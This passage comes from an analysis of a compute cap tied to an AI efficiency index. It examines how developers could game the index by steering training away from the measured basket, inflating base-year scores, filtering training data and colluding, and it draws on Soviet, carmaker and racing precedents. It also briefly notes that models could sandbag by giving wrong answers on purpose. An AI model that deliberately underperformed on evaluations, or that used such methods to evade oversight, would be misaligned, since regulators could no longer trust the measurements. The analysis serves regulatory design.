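Most of the theory still applies when the agent wants to lower the metric rather than raise it. Manheim and Garrabrant write the agent's goal under an incentive as its old goal plus the regulator's metric. Under an index-adjusted cap, the metric is subtracted instead, and the agent still looks for the easiest way to lower it. The regressional, extremal and causal variants of Goodhart's law don't depend on which direction a developer wants to move the metric.

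But the reversal removes a protection that examiners normally have. People who lack an ability need some trick, such as a leaked answer key, to raise their score, whereas anyone who knows the right answers can lower theirs by giving wrong ones.

In return, selection now works in the keeper's favour, because choosing the lowest compute on record picks out the developers who held back least. An examiner who chooses the highest scorers, by contrast, picks out the most successful cheats along with the best students.

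### Effort moves to what nobody measures

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the standard economic model of this problem. Its opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in favour of the narrow basics on the test. In the model, an agent divides attention among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for attention, a higher reward for a measured task leads the agent to give the others less attention.

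An index-adjusted cap penalizes performance on the measured tasks, and Holmstrom and Milgrom also cover this case. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time, but not whether the contractor is courteous and careful. The contractor devotes all attention to punctuality if it earns a bonus and none if it incurs a penalty. The best contract is a fixed fee with no bonus.

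The result is all-or-nothing because, in the model, an hour of work is equally burdensome to the contractor on any task. For a developer, the equivalent assumption is that an engineer's hour earns the same revenue on basket tasks as on any other work. Even the smallest penalty on basket scores would then move every hour to other work. In practice, an hour on basket tasks would earn more as developers neglected them, so only some of the hours would move.

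The problem would be smaller still if the tasks helped each other. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that rewarding teachers for teaching the basics does less harm, and may do good, when it makes higher-level thinking easier to teach. Likewise, if training on long programming jobs also improves a model's mathematics, a developer will struggle to improve its programming alone.

One of their general conclusions, that the incentive on a measured task should be weaker when the competing tasks are harder to measure, also applies here. The counterpart of the fixed fee is a cap that falls on a preset schedule regardless of the basket results. Such a cap gives nobody a reason to game the basket, but it is wrong whenever progress departs from the schedule. A cap that followed the index only partway would be a compromise, and a poor basket is a reason to stay closer to the schedule.

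Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure ones to another. A keeper could similarly pay an outside laboratory, whose own cap doesn't depend on the result, to reach the reference score with as little compute as possible.

### The angle between the basket and what matters

The economist George Baker gave this distortion a geometric form, which Gibbons presents with two tasks. An agent puts effort a₁ and a₂ into them. The value to the employer and the measured performance, leaving out random noise, are

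value = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂

measured performance = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂

The agent earns a salary plus b for each unit of measured performance, and effort costs ½a₁² + ½a₂². The agent's best choice is then a₁ = g₁b and a₂ = g₂b, so effort follows the weights in the measure whatever the employer actually values. The best bonus rate for the employer is

b* = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) ÷ (g₁² + g₂²) = (|f| ÷ |g|) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two sets of weights, drawn as arrows. If the arrows point the same way, cos θ is 1. If they are at right angles it is 0, and paying for the measure achieves nothing. As Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows, cos²θ is the share of the best achievable surplus that the measure can deliver when risk plays no part.

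The same geometry can describe a basket. Suppose a regulator worries about two abilities, science and hacking, with weights f = (3, 4). One basket tests only science, with weights (5, 0), and a second tests both, with weights (4, 3). An arrow of length 1 represents a developer's research effort for a year. The developer can train in the direction that most quickly raises the abilities the regulator worries about, (0.6, 0.8), or steer by putting all its effort into hacking, (0, 1).

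| | Balanced year (0.6, 0.8) | Steered year (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| True gain | 5 | 4 |
| Reading on the science-only basket | 3 | 0 |
| Reading on the mixed basket | 4.8 | 3 |

Suppose efficiency triples in the balanced year, and the keeper has scaled both baskets to measure that gain correctly. In the steered year, the true gain is 3^(4/5), or about 2.4-fold. The science-only basket shows no gain, and the mixed basket shows 3^(3/4.8), or about 2-fold. After one steered year, the cap is 2.4 times too high under the science-only basket and 1.2 times too high under the mixed basket.

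The angle θ is 53 degrees for the science-only basket and 16 degrees for the mixed one. In this setup, a developer can get sin θ of the best possible gain without moving the reading, or 80% with the science-only basket and 28% with the mixed one. Even the 28% overstates the danger from the mixed basket, because the developer would have to make its model worse at science to keep that reading flat.

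In Baker's model, a measure is good if the actions that raise it also raise the value it stands for. Correlation between the two is not enough, though it is commonly thought to be. A company's earnings and its share price may be highly correlated because the business cycle moves both, yet a manager whose pay depends on earnings will neglect long-term work that the share price reflects. A keeper could make the same mistake by picking tasks because their scores have historically tracked hacking ability, since growth in training compute can raise both.

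Budde adds that looking only at the weights can exaggerate the problem when tasks interact. The relevant angle is between what the agent ends up doing and what the employer would have wanted. In one example, where effort on either task makes the other easier, the alignment index rises from 1/2 to 3/4 with the weights unchanged. If nearly all training improved every ability together, even a lopsided basket would give a roughly accurate reading.

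### Breadth and weights

Adding tasks helps only if they cover abilities the basket was missing. Five more science exams would leave the science-only basket at 53 degrees.

Broadening the basket also reduces gaming only slowly. If ten abilities matter equally and improve independently, and the basket covers five of them, a developer can get 71% of the best possible gain without changing the index. With nine covered, the figure is still 32%, because the developer can put everything into the tenth. In *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, Gibbons and Kaplan (2015) describe an employer who can pay for a measure with a smaller angle to the employer's true goal, or for an additional measure to use alongside the old one. An index keeper with a limited testing budget faces the same choice, and should spend first on the most worrying ability that no task in the basket measures.

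The weights should reflect how much each ability concerns the regulator. A default statistical fit would instead roughly reward abilities for having more benchmarks. If a dangerous ability has a tiny weight, a developer can hide gains in it almost as easily as if the basket left it out.

The keeper of the index might also use the largest multiplier instead of an average. In the earlier four-task example, the index would then have been 4 instead of 2.45, and the developer would have had to hold back on all four tasks to lower it. But the largest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high, and an innocent breakthrough in one narrow task would tighten the cap for everybody.

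How easy a basket is to game also depends on how closely its weights match the weights customers apply when they decide what to pay for. If they match, a developer who cuts its reading by a tenth also cuts the commercial value of the year's work by a tenth. If customers mostly want programming and the basket is mostly science, the developer can steer its work away from the basket while losing very little commercial value. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) finds that a company may do best to appoint a manager who is biased towards the activity it measures worse, because the bias offsets strong incentives to favour the other activity. An index pulls developers away from the measured tasks, so a bias towards those tasks would be useful, and demand from paying customers could create it. Among tasks that track danger equally well, the keeper of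 the index should therefore prefer those that customers will pay for.

### The cost of distortion

A sceptic could reply that any finite basket can be gamed, so the choice of tasks hardly matters. Models have far more abilities than a basket has tasks, and as long as some of those abilities can improve independently, training can improve a model without changing any basket score. Hiding the tasks makes it harder to work out how to do this, but not impossible. Manheim likewise considers some distortion unavoidable in any metric.

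The sceptic is right that developers can game any basket, but a developer also has to consider how much it gives up for each unit of error it adds to the cap. In the two-ability example, a developer that moves from a balanced year to pure hacking gives up the same amount under either basket. The move hides 80% of a normal year's progress under the science-only basket and about 18% under the mixed one. The developer therefore gives up more than four times as much for each unit of error under the mixed basket.

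Whether that is expensive enough depends on how much a higher cap is worth, and nobody has measured either amount. The calculation also covers only distortion through training. Adding tasks to the basket does much less to make sandbagging harder, because a model that can give wrong answers on purpose can do so on forty tasks almost as easily as on four.

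## Why a developer might want a low reading

A developer that steers away from the basket accepts lower scores than its models could achieve this year in exchange for a higher cap next year. Soviet factory managers made a similar trade for decades, and economists have since worked out when it is worth making. No developer has yet faced this choice under an effective-compute index, so the evidence comes from economic models, a few experiments and the behaviour of firms in other industries.

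### Soviet factories and the ratchet

Soviet planners gave each factory an output target and tended to raise it once the factory had beaten it. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) reports that a director whose factory fell one percentage point short of its monthly plan lost a bonus worth 20% to 50% of basic salary. The figures come from a 1957 book by the American economist Joseph Berliner, who drew on interviews with Soviet emigrants. Berliner also described managers who hoarded plant capacity, workers and materials. This made the next target safer, because a factory that used all its capacity would soon have a target with no slack.

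Soviet managers also overstated their output. Harrison describes *pripiski*, the fictional goods they added to their reports to appear to have met the plan. Managers had reason both to hide capacity and to inflate output, because the safest figure to report was slightly above the plan, whatever the factory could really produce. A developer under an index might likewise aim for a middling score, high enough to sell its models but low enough to keep the cap loose.

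Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled a firm that weighs today's reward for good performance against tougher targets later. A simple linear rule shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a firm earns b for each unit of output above its target, and the planner then moves the target by a fraction λ of the difference:

next target = current target + λ × (output − current target)

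An extra unit of output earns b now. It also raises the next target by λ, the one after that by λ(1 − λ), and so on, and each of those increases costs the firm money. If the interest rate per period is r, the extra unit is worth only

b × r ÷ (r + λ)

to the firm in total. With λ = 0 the firm keeps the full b. With λ = 1 and an interest rate of 10%, it keeps one eleventh. An index-adjusted cap corresponds to λ = 1, because it passes on the whole of the measured gain.

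### A planner who cannot commit

In Weitzman's model, the planner announces a rule and sticks to it. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole thought this unrealistic. In their *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (working paper 1983, journal article 1985), the planner sets the terms for each period after seeing what the factory produced in the last one.

The factory has either high or low productivity, and only the factory knows which. For an output y, the planner pays a fixed sum a (which can be negative) plus a bonus b per unit, so

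profit = a + b × y − c(y)

where c(y) is the cost of production, which is lower in a high-productivity factory. The planner wants even a low-productivity factory to operate, and sets a just high enough for it to break even. A high-productivity factory on the same terms makes a profit. But if the planner learns that its productivity is high, the planner lowers a until that profit is gone.

There are two periods. In the first, a high-productivity factory can produce y_H, the output that earns it most at the current bonus, or it can pass for a low-productivity factory by producing the smaller amount y_L. Writing c_H for its costs, hiding loses it

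Δ = [b × y_H − c_H(y_H)] − [b × y_L − c_H(y_L)]

in the first period. In return it makes a profit π(ν) in the second, where ν is how likely the planner then thinks it is that productivity is low. This profit rises with ν, because a planner who is more convinced offers better terms. Let ν₀ be the planner's initial belief and δ the value today of one unit of profit next period. Freixas and colleagues show that exactly one of three things happens.

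| Condition | What a high-productivity factory does in period 1 |
|---|---|
| Δ ≤ δ × π(ν₀) | Always hides |
| δ × π(ν₀) < Δ < δ × π(1) | Hides some of the time |
| Δ ≥ δ × π(1) | Never hides |

Suppose producing y costs y² ÷ 2 in a low-productivity factory and y² ÷ 4 in a high-productivity one, and the bonus is 1 per unit. The high-productivity factory would normally produce 2, but it can pass for a low-productivity one by producing 1. That reduces its profit by 0.25. If the planner is convinced and the bonus stays the same, the factory makes 0.5 in the second period. It will therefore hide its productivity at least some of the time if δ is greater than 0.5.

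The planner can respond by paying a higher bonus in the first period, which makes hiding more expensive with cost functions like these. A regulator could try something similar by making good basket scores more valuable, for instance by buying AI services from the developers that score best.

The lack of commitment also weakens the simplest protection against gaming, which is to lower the cap on a preset schedule and ignore the test results. That works only if developers believe the regulator will keep to the schedule. If a model trained at the cap proved far better at hacking than expected, the regulator would face great pressure to cut the cap early. A developer who expects this has a reason to hide its progress even though no formula links the cap to its scores. Developers would have the same reason under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, because officials would consider test results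 when they revise the thresholds.

Experiments give the theory some support. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects when there was no competition in the labour market and almost none when there was. With competition, an employer who squeezes productive workers may lose them to another employer. A developer under a national cap could perhaps move abroad, but a treaty covering every country with large AI data centres would leave it nowhere to go, so competition probably wouldn't help. Evidence from real firms is harder to interpret because the tests in earlier studies can detect a ratchet effect where none exists, as *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) shows.

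### A two-period example

Suppose methods improve threefold during year 1, when the cap is 10^25 FLOP, and only one developer's models determine the reading. The developer can let the keeper measure the whole gain or arrange for it to measure only a twofold gain.

| | Reading of 3 | Reading of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cap in year 2 (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| Effective compute at that cap (FLOP) | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 |

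The lower reading lets the developer use 50% more effective compute than before, whereas showing the full gain would leave the permitted amount unchanged. At a threefold gain per year, that extra 50% equals about four months of progress in methods.

Let V(E) be the profit the developer expects in year 2 from training with effective compute E, and let L be the profit it loses in year 1 because of its weak scores. Steering pays if

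δ × [V(1.5 × 10^25) − V(1.0 × 10^25)] > L

This is the factory's choice again, with L in place of Δ and the extra profit in place of π.

Under the equations that Ho and colleagues fitted, to turn a threefold reading into a twofold one, the developer must give up k × ln(3 ÷ 2) of ability on the basket tasks this year, where k is the return to compute. This is a small loss, and the looser cap lets the developer gain the same amount of ability on all tasks next year.

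The gain and the loss from steering both grow roughly in proportion to the size of the deception, so steering is worthwhile if a unit of ability across the board next year, after discounting, is worth more to the developer than a unit of ability on the basket this year. That seems likely if the basket consists of exam questions that few customers care about, and less likely if it consists of programming tasks that customers pay for. The developer loses even less if it has used the effort it saved to improve its models at something else.

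A low reading raises the cap for only a year. The keeper compares today's models with those of the base year, so the cap will drop to its proper level as soon as the developer shows its best methods. To keep the cap above that level, the developer has to accept weak scores every year. But a single year may be enough if the developer uses the higher cap to train one large model that it can sell, or use in its own research, for several years.

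### The pull of high scores

In the known cases of AI benchmark gaming, scores are pushed up. Developers advertise benchmark results when they release a model, and good results attract customers and investors. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that preparation for the type of test explained nearly all of newer models' advantage on two popular benchmarks.

A company whose rivals release new models every few weeks could lose a great deal of business by looking four months behind, while the higher cap is a year away and might never come. This is a serious objection to the idea that developers would steer away from the basket, since a high L and a low δ both favour honesty.

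The objection that low scores would hurt sales is weaker if buyers pay little attention to the basket. A developer can advertise its results on other benchmarks, and customers who try a model on their own work will notice that it is better than its basket scores suggest.

In the base year, a developer can loosen later caps by scoring well, because unusually good base-year scores make later progress look smaller. Suppose a developer tunes its base-year models to the basket so heavily that they reach a score of 60 with half the usual compute, then returns to its normal practice. Every later multiplier will be half what it should be and every later cap twice as high, and the developer never has to publish a weak score. The keeper encourages this tuning if it announces the basket before the base-year models are finished.

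### Everyone gains from a looser cap

The analysis so far has assumed that a single developer determines the reading and keeps the benefit. In practice a cap would apply to all developers. Each would gain from a looser cap, but weak scores would hurt only the developer that had them, so each would prefer that its rivals underperform.

A higher cap doesn't improve a developer's position relative to its rivals, since everyone's permitted effective compute rises in the same proportion. It does benefit a developer that can sell more, or charge more, when all models are better. A rich developer has a further reason to want a higher cap, because a lower one makes training a model at the limit cheaper, so more competitors can afford it and wealth becomes less of an advantage.

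How much this collective problem protects the index depends on how the keeper combines the results. The keeper can use the best model, meaning the lowest compute anyone has needed to reach the reference score, or average across developers. Suppose five developers have equally good methods, the true gain is threefold, and each developer that steers shows only a twofold gain. The average in this table is a geometric mean.

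| Developers that steer | Reading, best model | Effective compute at the cap | Reading, average | Effective compute at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 3 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| One | 3 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 2.77 | 1.08 × 10^25 |
| Four | 3 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 2.17 | 1.38 × 10^25 |
| All five | 2 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 2 | 1.5 × 10^25 |

Under the best-model rule, one honest developer is enough to keep the reading correct, and no developer gains by manipulating it while acting alone. If the index uses an average instead, a single developer can move it slightly.

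The rules also differ in how stable an agreement to steer would be. Suppose the extra 50% of effective compute is worth $100 million to each developer, with smaller increases worth proportionately less on a logarithmic scale, and weak scores cost a developer $40 million. Under the average rule, each developer that steers adds $20 million to every developer's profits, including its own, and loses $40 million. If all five steered, each would be $60 million better off. But a developer that left the steering to the other four would be $80 million better off, so an agreement among them would need some way to punish cheats.

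Under the best-model rule, a developer that breaks the agreement lowers the cap for everyone, including itself, so it saves $40 million but loses $100 million. An agreement is therefore hard to start, because it is worthless until everyone joins. Once it exists, no developer wants to leave unless it could win enough customers from its underperforming rivals to make up the difference. An agreement is also easier to reach among three or four leading companies than among twenty.

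So the best-model rule is mainly vulnerable to collusion, and the average rule to single firms. A single firm can lower the reading under the best-model rule only if it is ahead of the others. If the leader has improved threefold and everyone else twofold, the leader can bring the reading down to 2 on its own, but no lower, because its rivals' models would still show a twofold improvement.

Averaging across models instead of developers would be much worse. If four honest developers submitted one model each and a fifth submitted ten that each showed only a twofold gain, the reading would fall to about 2.2 and permitted effective compute would rise by a third. For a legal limit, the best-model rule looks better, even though lucky test results push its readings too high.

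### A government that protects its developers

A government can solve the collective problem for the companies in its own country by ordering all of them to hold back, compensating any that lose sales, and punishing any that disobey. Under a treaty, it may also control inspectors' access to the best models. Governments have falsified official price indices before, so they might tamper with this index too.

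Under a best-model rule, a state can lower the reading only if its developers are ahead. Suppose the original cap was 10^25 FLOP, and methods have since improved threefold in state A and twofold in state B.

| | A reveals its methods | A hides them |
|---|---|---|
| Cap (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| Effective compute in A (FLOP) | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Effective compute in B (FLOP) | 6.7 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 |

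State B also gains when A hides its methods, because an accurate index would base B's cap on methods B doesn't have. B's government might suspect the truth and still not press for stricter testing. It would have more reason to object if it feared what A could build with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute. A has a second motive for secrecy, since B would learn from a published reading of 3 that much better methods exist.

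The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives council members a veto over changes to the thresholds, so a state that wanted to keep the cap high could openly block a cut. An automatic index would remove that option. This is one of its attractions, but it would also give such a state more reason to interfere with the measurement.

### Carmakers and the 2021 baseline

European carmakers have faced a similar incentive. For years their official CO2 figures were too low. By 2017, the gap between emissions in the old laboratory test (NEDC) and emissions on the road had reached almost 40%, according to *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles*, a report by the European Commission's research centre (Suarez, Komnos and colleagues, 2023). The EU phased in a stricter test (WLTP) between 2017 and 2020.

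During the changeover, carmakers still had to meet the existing target of 95 grams of CO2 per kilometre on the old test. The Commission had proposed a 2025 target 15% below 2021 emissions on the new test. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, pointed out that a carmaker could therefore loosen its later targets by reporting high emissions on the new test while meeting the current target on the old one.

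In July 2018 the Commission said it had evidence that manufacturers were inflating their emissions figures. Transport & Environment's *Ending the cheating and collusion* (2018) quotes the findings. On the new test, manufacturers declared emissions that were on average 4.5% higher than the measured values, and up to 13% higher for individual vehicle types. Some had also raised the measured values, by starting the test with a depleted battery or by disabling the system that switches off the engine when the car stops. Manufacturers denied any trickery. Declaring a value above the measured one was legal at the time, because the rules set only a lower limit on declared values.

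The EU remedied this with a 2019 law that based the 2025 and 2030 targets on measured values. Separate regulations required most manufacturers to submit the measured values of their cars registered in 2020. Suarez and colleagues found that declared values for non-electric cars were on average 4.8% higher than measured ones. Transport & Environment (2024) calculates that the 95-gram target translates to about 115 grams on the new test using declared values, whereas measured values gave a reference of 110.1 grams. After the 15% cut, the 2025 target is 93.6 grams instead of about 98. A manufacturer over the limit is fined €95 per gram for every car sold, so the difference could be worth around €400 a car.

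A carmaker could gain from overstating its CO2 figures in 2020, whatever its competitors did. For 2021 to 2024, the EU converted each manufacturer's target to the new test using that manufacturer's own declared values, so a company that declared 5% too much in 2020 raised its own target by 5% for four years. Only the targets from 2025 onwards depend on an industry-wide average. Transport & Environment overlooks this private benefit and treats the overstatement as a collective problem. It argues that carmakers must have colluded, because many countries tax cars by their CO2 figures and a company that inflated its own would have put itself at a disadvantage.

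The 2019 law removed the shared benefit but not the private one, and the excess in 2020 was about as large as the Commission had found in 2018. This suggests that later industry-wide targets were not the main reason for the high declarations, though the two samples differ too much for a firm conclusion. Manufacturers also leave a margin so that cars coming off the production line don't fail later checks, which Suarez and colleagues accept as a justifiable reason for high declarations. Average margins ranged from under 2% at Hyundai and Kia to over 6% at Seat and Ford's German company.

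An index keeper can copy the remedy by running its own tests and ignoring the scores developers report. But testing doesn't help if the company has prepared the car or model to do badly. The case also weakens the argument that developers will always want high scores. Carmakers had benefited from flattering test results for many years, but some began to inflate their emissions figures as soon as a bad result benefited them more.

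### Hidden speed in endurance racing

In some classes of endurance racing, officials adjust the cars, for example by adding weight or limiting engine power, so that different makes can compete on even terms. This is called balance of performance. A manufacturer whose cars seem slow before a race can expect more lenient treatment, so it has a reason to hide their speed. Hiding it is called "sandbagging", a term that is probably most common in racing.

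Five Lamborghinis entered the Daytona 24 Hours in January 2016. The fastest set a lap more than 1.3 seconds quicker than the class-winning Audi's best, according to Tate, in *Lamborghini teams handed penalties for BoP violations in Rolex 24*. The organiser, IMSA, impounded and tested the engines. It then added five minutes to each car's finishing time, took away championship points and fined Lamborghini $25,000, as RACER's *IMSA* (2016) reports. The best-placed Lamborghini dropped from fifth to tenth.

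IMSA relied on a rule that manufacturers are expected to supply valid data for the balancing process. Lamborghini replied that its cars had always complied with the technical regulations and had passed the post-race inspections (RACER, *Lamborghini questions Daytona penalty*, 2016). Both sides could be right, because a legal car can still be faster than the officials had reason to expect.

For the 2024 Rolex 24, IMSA introduced a system in which manufacturers helped determine and declare their own cars' performance. CorvetteBlogger's *Ferrari and BWM Sandbagging at the Rolex 24* (2024) reports that BMW and Ferrari then raced faster than IMSA had expected. Both lost manufacturers' points and paid fines of $25,000. Ferrari had won one of the two classes concerned. A fine of that size is unlikely to deter a large carmaker, so the loss of points was presumably the greater penalty.

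A racing manufacturer that hides its speed keeps the benefit for itself, as did carmakers that inflated their own targets for 2021 to 2024. These precedents show the danger of giving each developer its own cap based on its own efficiency. Individual caps might seem fairer to developers with poor methods, but a developer that hid its efficiency would keep the whole benefit. Under a common index it would have to share that benefit with its competitors, which helps discourage gaming. Neither precedent shows that firms will make a sacrifice for a shared benefit.

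IMSA also had the advantage that a racing team gains from hidden speed only by using it on the track, where officials time every lap. An index keeper would lack this advantage because a developer can use a model's hidden abilities in its own research without showing them to anyone.

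## Whether basket scores can be held down without losing other abilities

Steering is worthwhile only if a developer loses little profit from weak basket scores. The loss is small if abilities can vary independently, because the developer can then neglect the basket tasks and still sell an excellent model, but it is large if abilities rise and fall together, because the developer can then lower the scores only by building a worse model. The evidence seems to conflict on whether abilities can be separated. Existing models that score well on one benchmark nearly always score well on others, but researchers have removed one ability while barely affecting the rest by leaving chosen material out of a model's training data.

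### One factor behind most benchmark scores

The usual way to look for a shared ability is principal component analysis. Given a table of many models' scores on many benchmarks, it finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, called the first component. Each later component captures as much as possible of the variation that is left. With ten unrelated benchmarks and plenty of models, each component would capture about a tenth of the variation.

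Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed the benchmark scores of 77 open models from 21 families. Three components captured about 97% of the variation. The first was roughly an average of all the scores, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflected programming. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that the analysis used only seven benchmarks, but that the components predicted performance on more complex tasks outside those seven better than training compute or model size did.

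Four later studies, which used other models and newer tests, also found a single dominant component or factor, though its share of the variation differs a good deal between them. They are Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (2026).

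| Source | Data | Share of variation explained by the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards, models with at least 8 scores | About 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *One Capability or Many?* | Frontier models, 12 benchmarks | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |

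For comparison, Krakauer gives 40% to 60% as the typical figure for batteries of human cognitive tests.

Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs within a category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. So a mathematics test predicts how models will rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts their ranking on another mathematics test.

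The shared factor also extends to long tasks. Ho and colleagues compared their ability scores with METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The ability score predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85. Single benchmarks had a median R² of 0.62, and the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified predicted worse than guessing the average.

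The variation left after the first component is small but not random. Epoch AI's second, only borderline significant component gives positive weight to agentic tasks such as operating a computer, and negative weight to video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it are all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest are all OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic focused on agentic coding, and that without separate investment its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

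A developer can bias an index with only a small gap between basket scores and other abilities. If the first component, general ability, explains 80% of the variation in scores, the unexplained part on a typical benchmark has a standard deviation half that of general ability, since √(0.2 ÷ 0.8) = 0.5. The abilities Ho and colleagues list for 17 well-known models have a standard deviation of about 0.37 on their scale, which would put that of the unexplained part at about 0.18. To make a threefold gain look twofold, a developer has to lower measured ability by only 0.07 on that scale. The comparison is rough, because some of the unexplained part is test noise and a basket of many benchmarks would average much of it away. But unsteered models' scores on single benchmarks already differ from what their general ability predicts by more than a steering developer would need.

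### Why existing models can't settle the question

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce this pattern, with much the same benchmark scores in each. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, but developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

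Steering is nearly impossible in the deep world, whereas in the contingent world a developer only has to stop funding the work that raises basket scores. Epoch AI treats the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world, and thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. That spending is still inconclusive, because specialised training might also improve abilities it wasn't aimed at.

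A high correlation in the past between basket scores and other abilities doesn't show what happens once a developer has a reason to neglect one of them. The models in these analyses came from developers that wanted good scores on everything. Krakauer notes that companies optimise against known benchmarks, and that early models are bad at everything while later ones are good at everything. Epoch AI similarly warns that any benchmark will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one, but benchmarks may disagree about models released within a year of each other.

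A cap would narrow the range further, because the leading models would all have about the same training compute. Suppose general ability accounts for 80% of the variation on each of two benchmarks, and the rest is specific to each one. Their correlation is then 0.8. If the cap reduces the standard deviation of general ability to a quarter of its former size, its variance falls from 0.8 to 0.05, and the correlation becomes

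0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.2) = 0.2

Nobody has steered in this example. The abilities were never as tightly bound as the first correlation suggested.

Krakauer may have found an early sign of such a change. On a battery of four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from the period after reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, as Krakauer acknowledges, and the 79% in *One Capability or Many?* comes from more recent models. A better test is to leave something out of a model's training and measure which other abilities it loses.

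### Leaving material out of training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran that test on knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). One was trained on all the data. For the others, a filter first removed documents containing terms typical of the hazardous subject. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of documents from the main training stage and 9.4% from a shorter final stage.

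The target was WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. The unfiltered model scored about 50% on the public version, where guessing gives 25%. Filtering lowered scores substantially, and to chance on a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. O'Brien and colleagues saw no net loss on tests of non-biological knowledge, physical common sense and reading comprehension. However, *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, reports a slight drop on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, under the strictest filter.

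They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of papers from the hazardous field. Scores rose, but after 10,000 training steps they were still noticeably below the unfiltered model's. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text restored none of the knowledge. But the filtered models could still use information they were given. When the researchers put the relevant passage in the prompt, these models answered nearly as well as the unfiltered one.

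Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report a milder effect at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the pretraining data lowered accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, and left useful abilities intact.

The main follow-ups from 2026 cover more fields and a wider range of model sizes, though their largest language model is smaller than the ones O'Brien and colleagues trained. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The training data for the filtered models in this series excluded papers on cybersecurity and nuclear physics, as well as code in Lisp, a rarely used programming language. Larger filtered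 models fell further behind unfiltered ones in the excluded fields, but their performance on everything else stayed close to that of unfiltered models.

Roland and colleagues suggest a reason for the effect of size. Small models mostly learn the general structure of language, which they can pick up from any text. A larger share of what big models learn is specific to a field, and they can't get that from other material. If this holds for leading models, omission would work better on them than it did in the experiments, but nobody has shown that it does.

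Their measure, the compute ratio, is the fraction of its training run that an unfiltered model needed to predict text in the field as well as the fully trained filtered model. A ratio of 0.25 means ordinary training would have needed only a quarter of the compute, so the filtered model makes methods look four times less efficient in that field. But the filtering has to be thorough to have this much effect. When the researchers labelled only half of the training data, the filter let the unlabelled half through, and the average ratio in the left-out fields was 0.85.

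Rathi and Radford also tried filtering whole documents, as well as the word-by-word filtering that produced their 7,000-fold loss of efficiency in medicine. The cruder filter produced a loss of about 30-fold. If a basket has n equally weighted tasks, the index is their geometric mean, and a developer makes one task look R times less efficient, then the index falls by a factor of

R^(1/n)

With R = 30, the index is too low by a factor of 2.3 for a basket of four tasks and 1.2 for a basket of twenty. This error doesn't grow every year, because a filtered model still benefits from better methods, only from a lower starting point. To keep widening the gap, the developer would have to leave out more material each year.

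### What else the model loses

Filtering mainly damages performance on the subject closest to the one filtered out. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the medical experiment with models of up to about a billion parameters and measured how much worse filtering made each model at predicting the correct answers to exam questions. The results for their largest models are below, with higher numbers meaning more damage.

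| | Filtering documents | Filtering word by word |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1.27 | 3.04 |
| Biology | 0.44 | 1.01 |
| General subjects | 0.03 | 0.12 |

Biology suffered about a third as much as medicine, and general subjects between 2% and 4% as much.

Leaving material out of the training data can even improve a model's other abilities. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that models trained without biology became slightly better at predicting general text, because more of their training compute went to other subjects. Glarou and Jaggi's document filter had the same small benefit. A developer who omits a field that few customers ask about may therefore have a better product.

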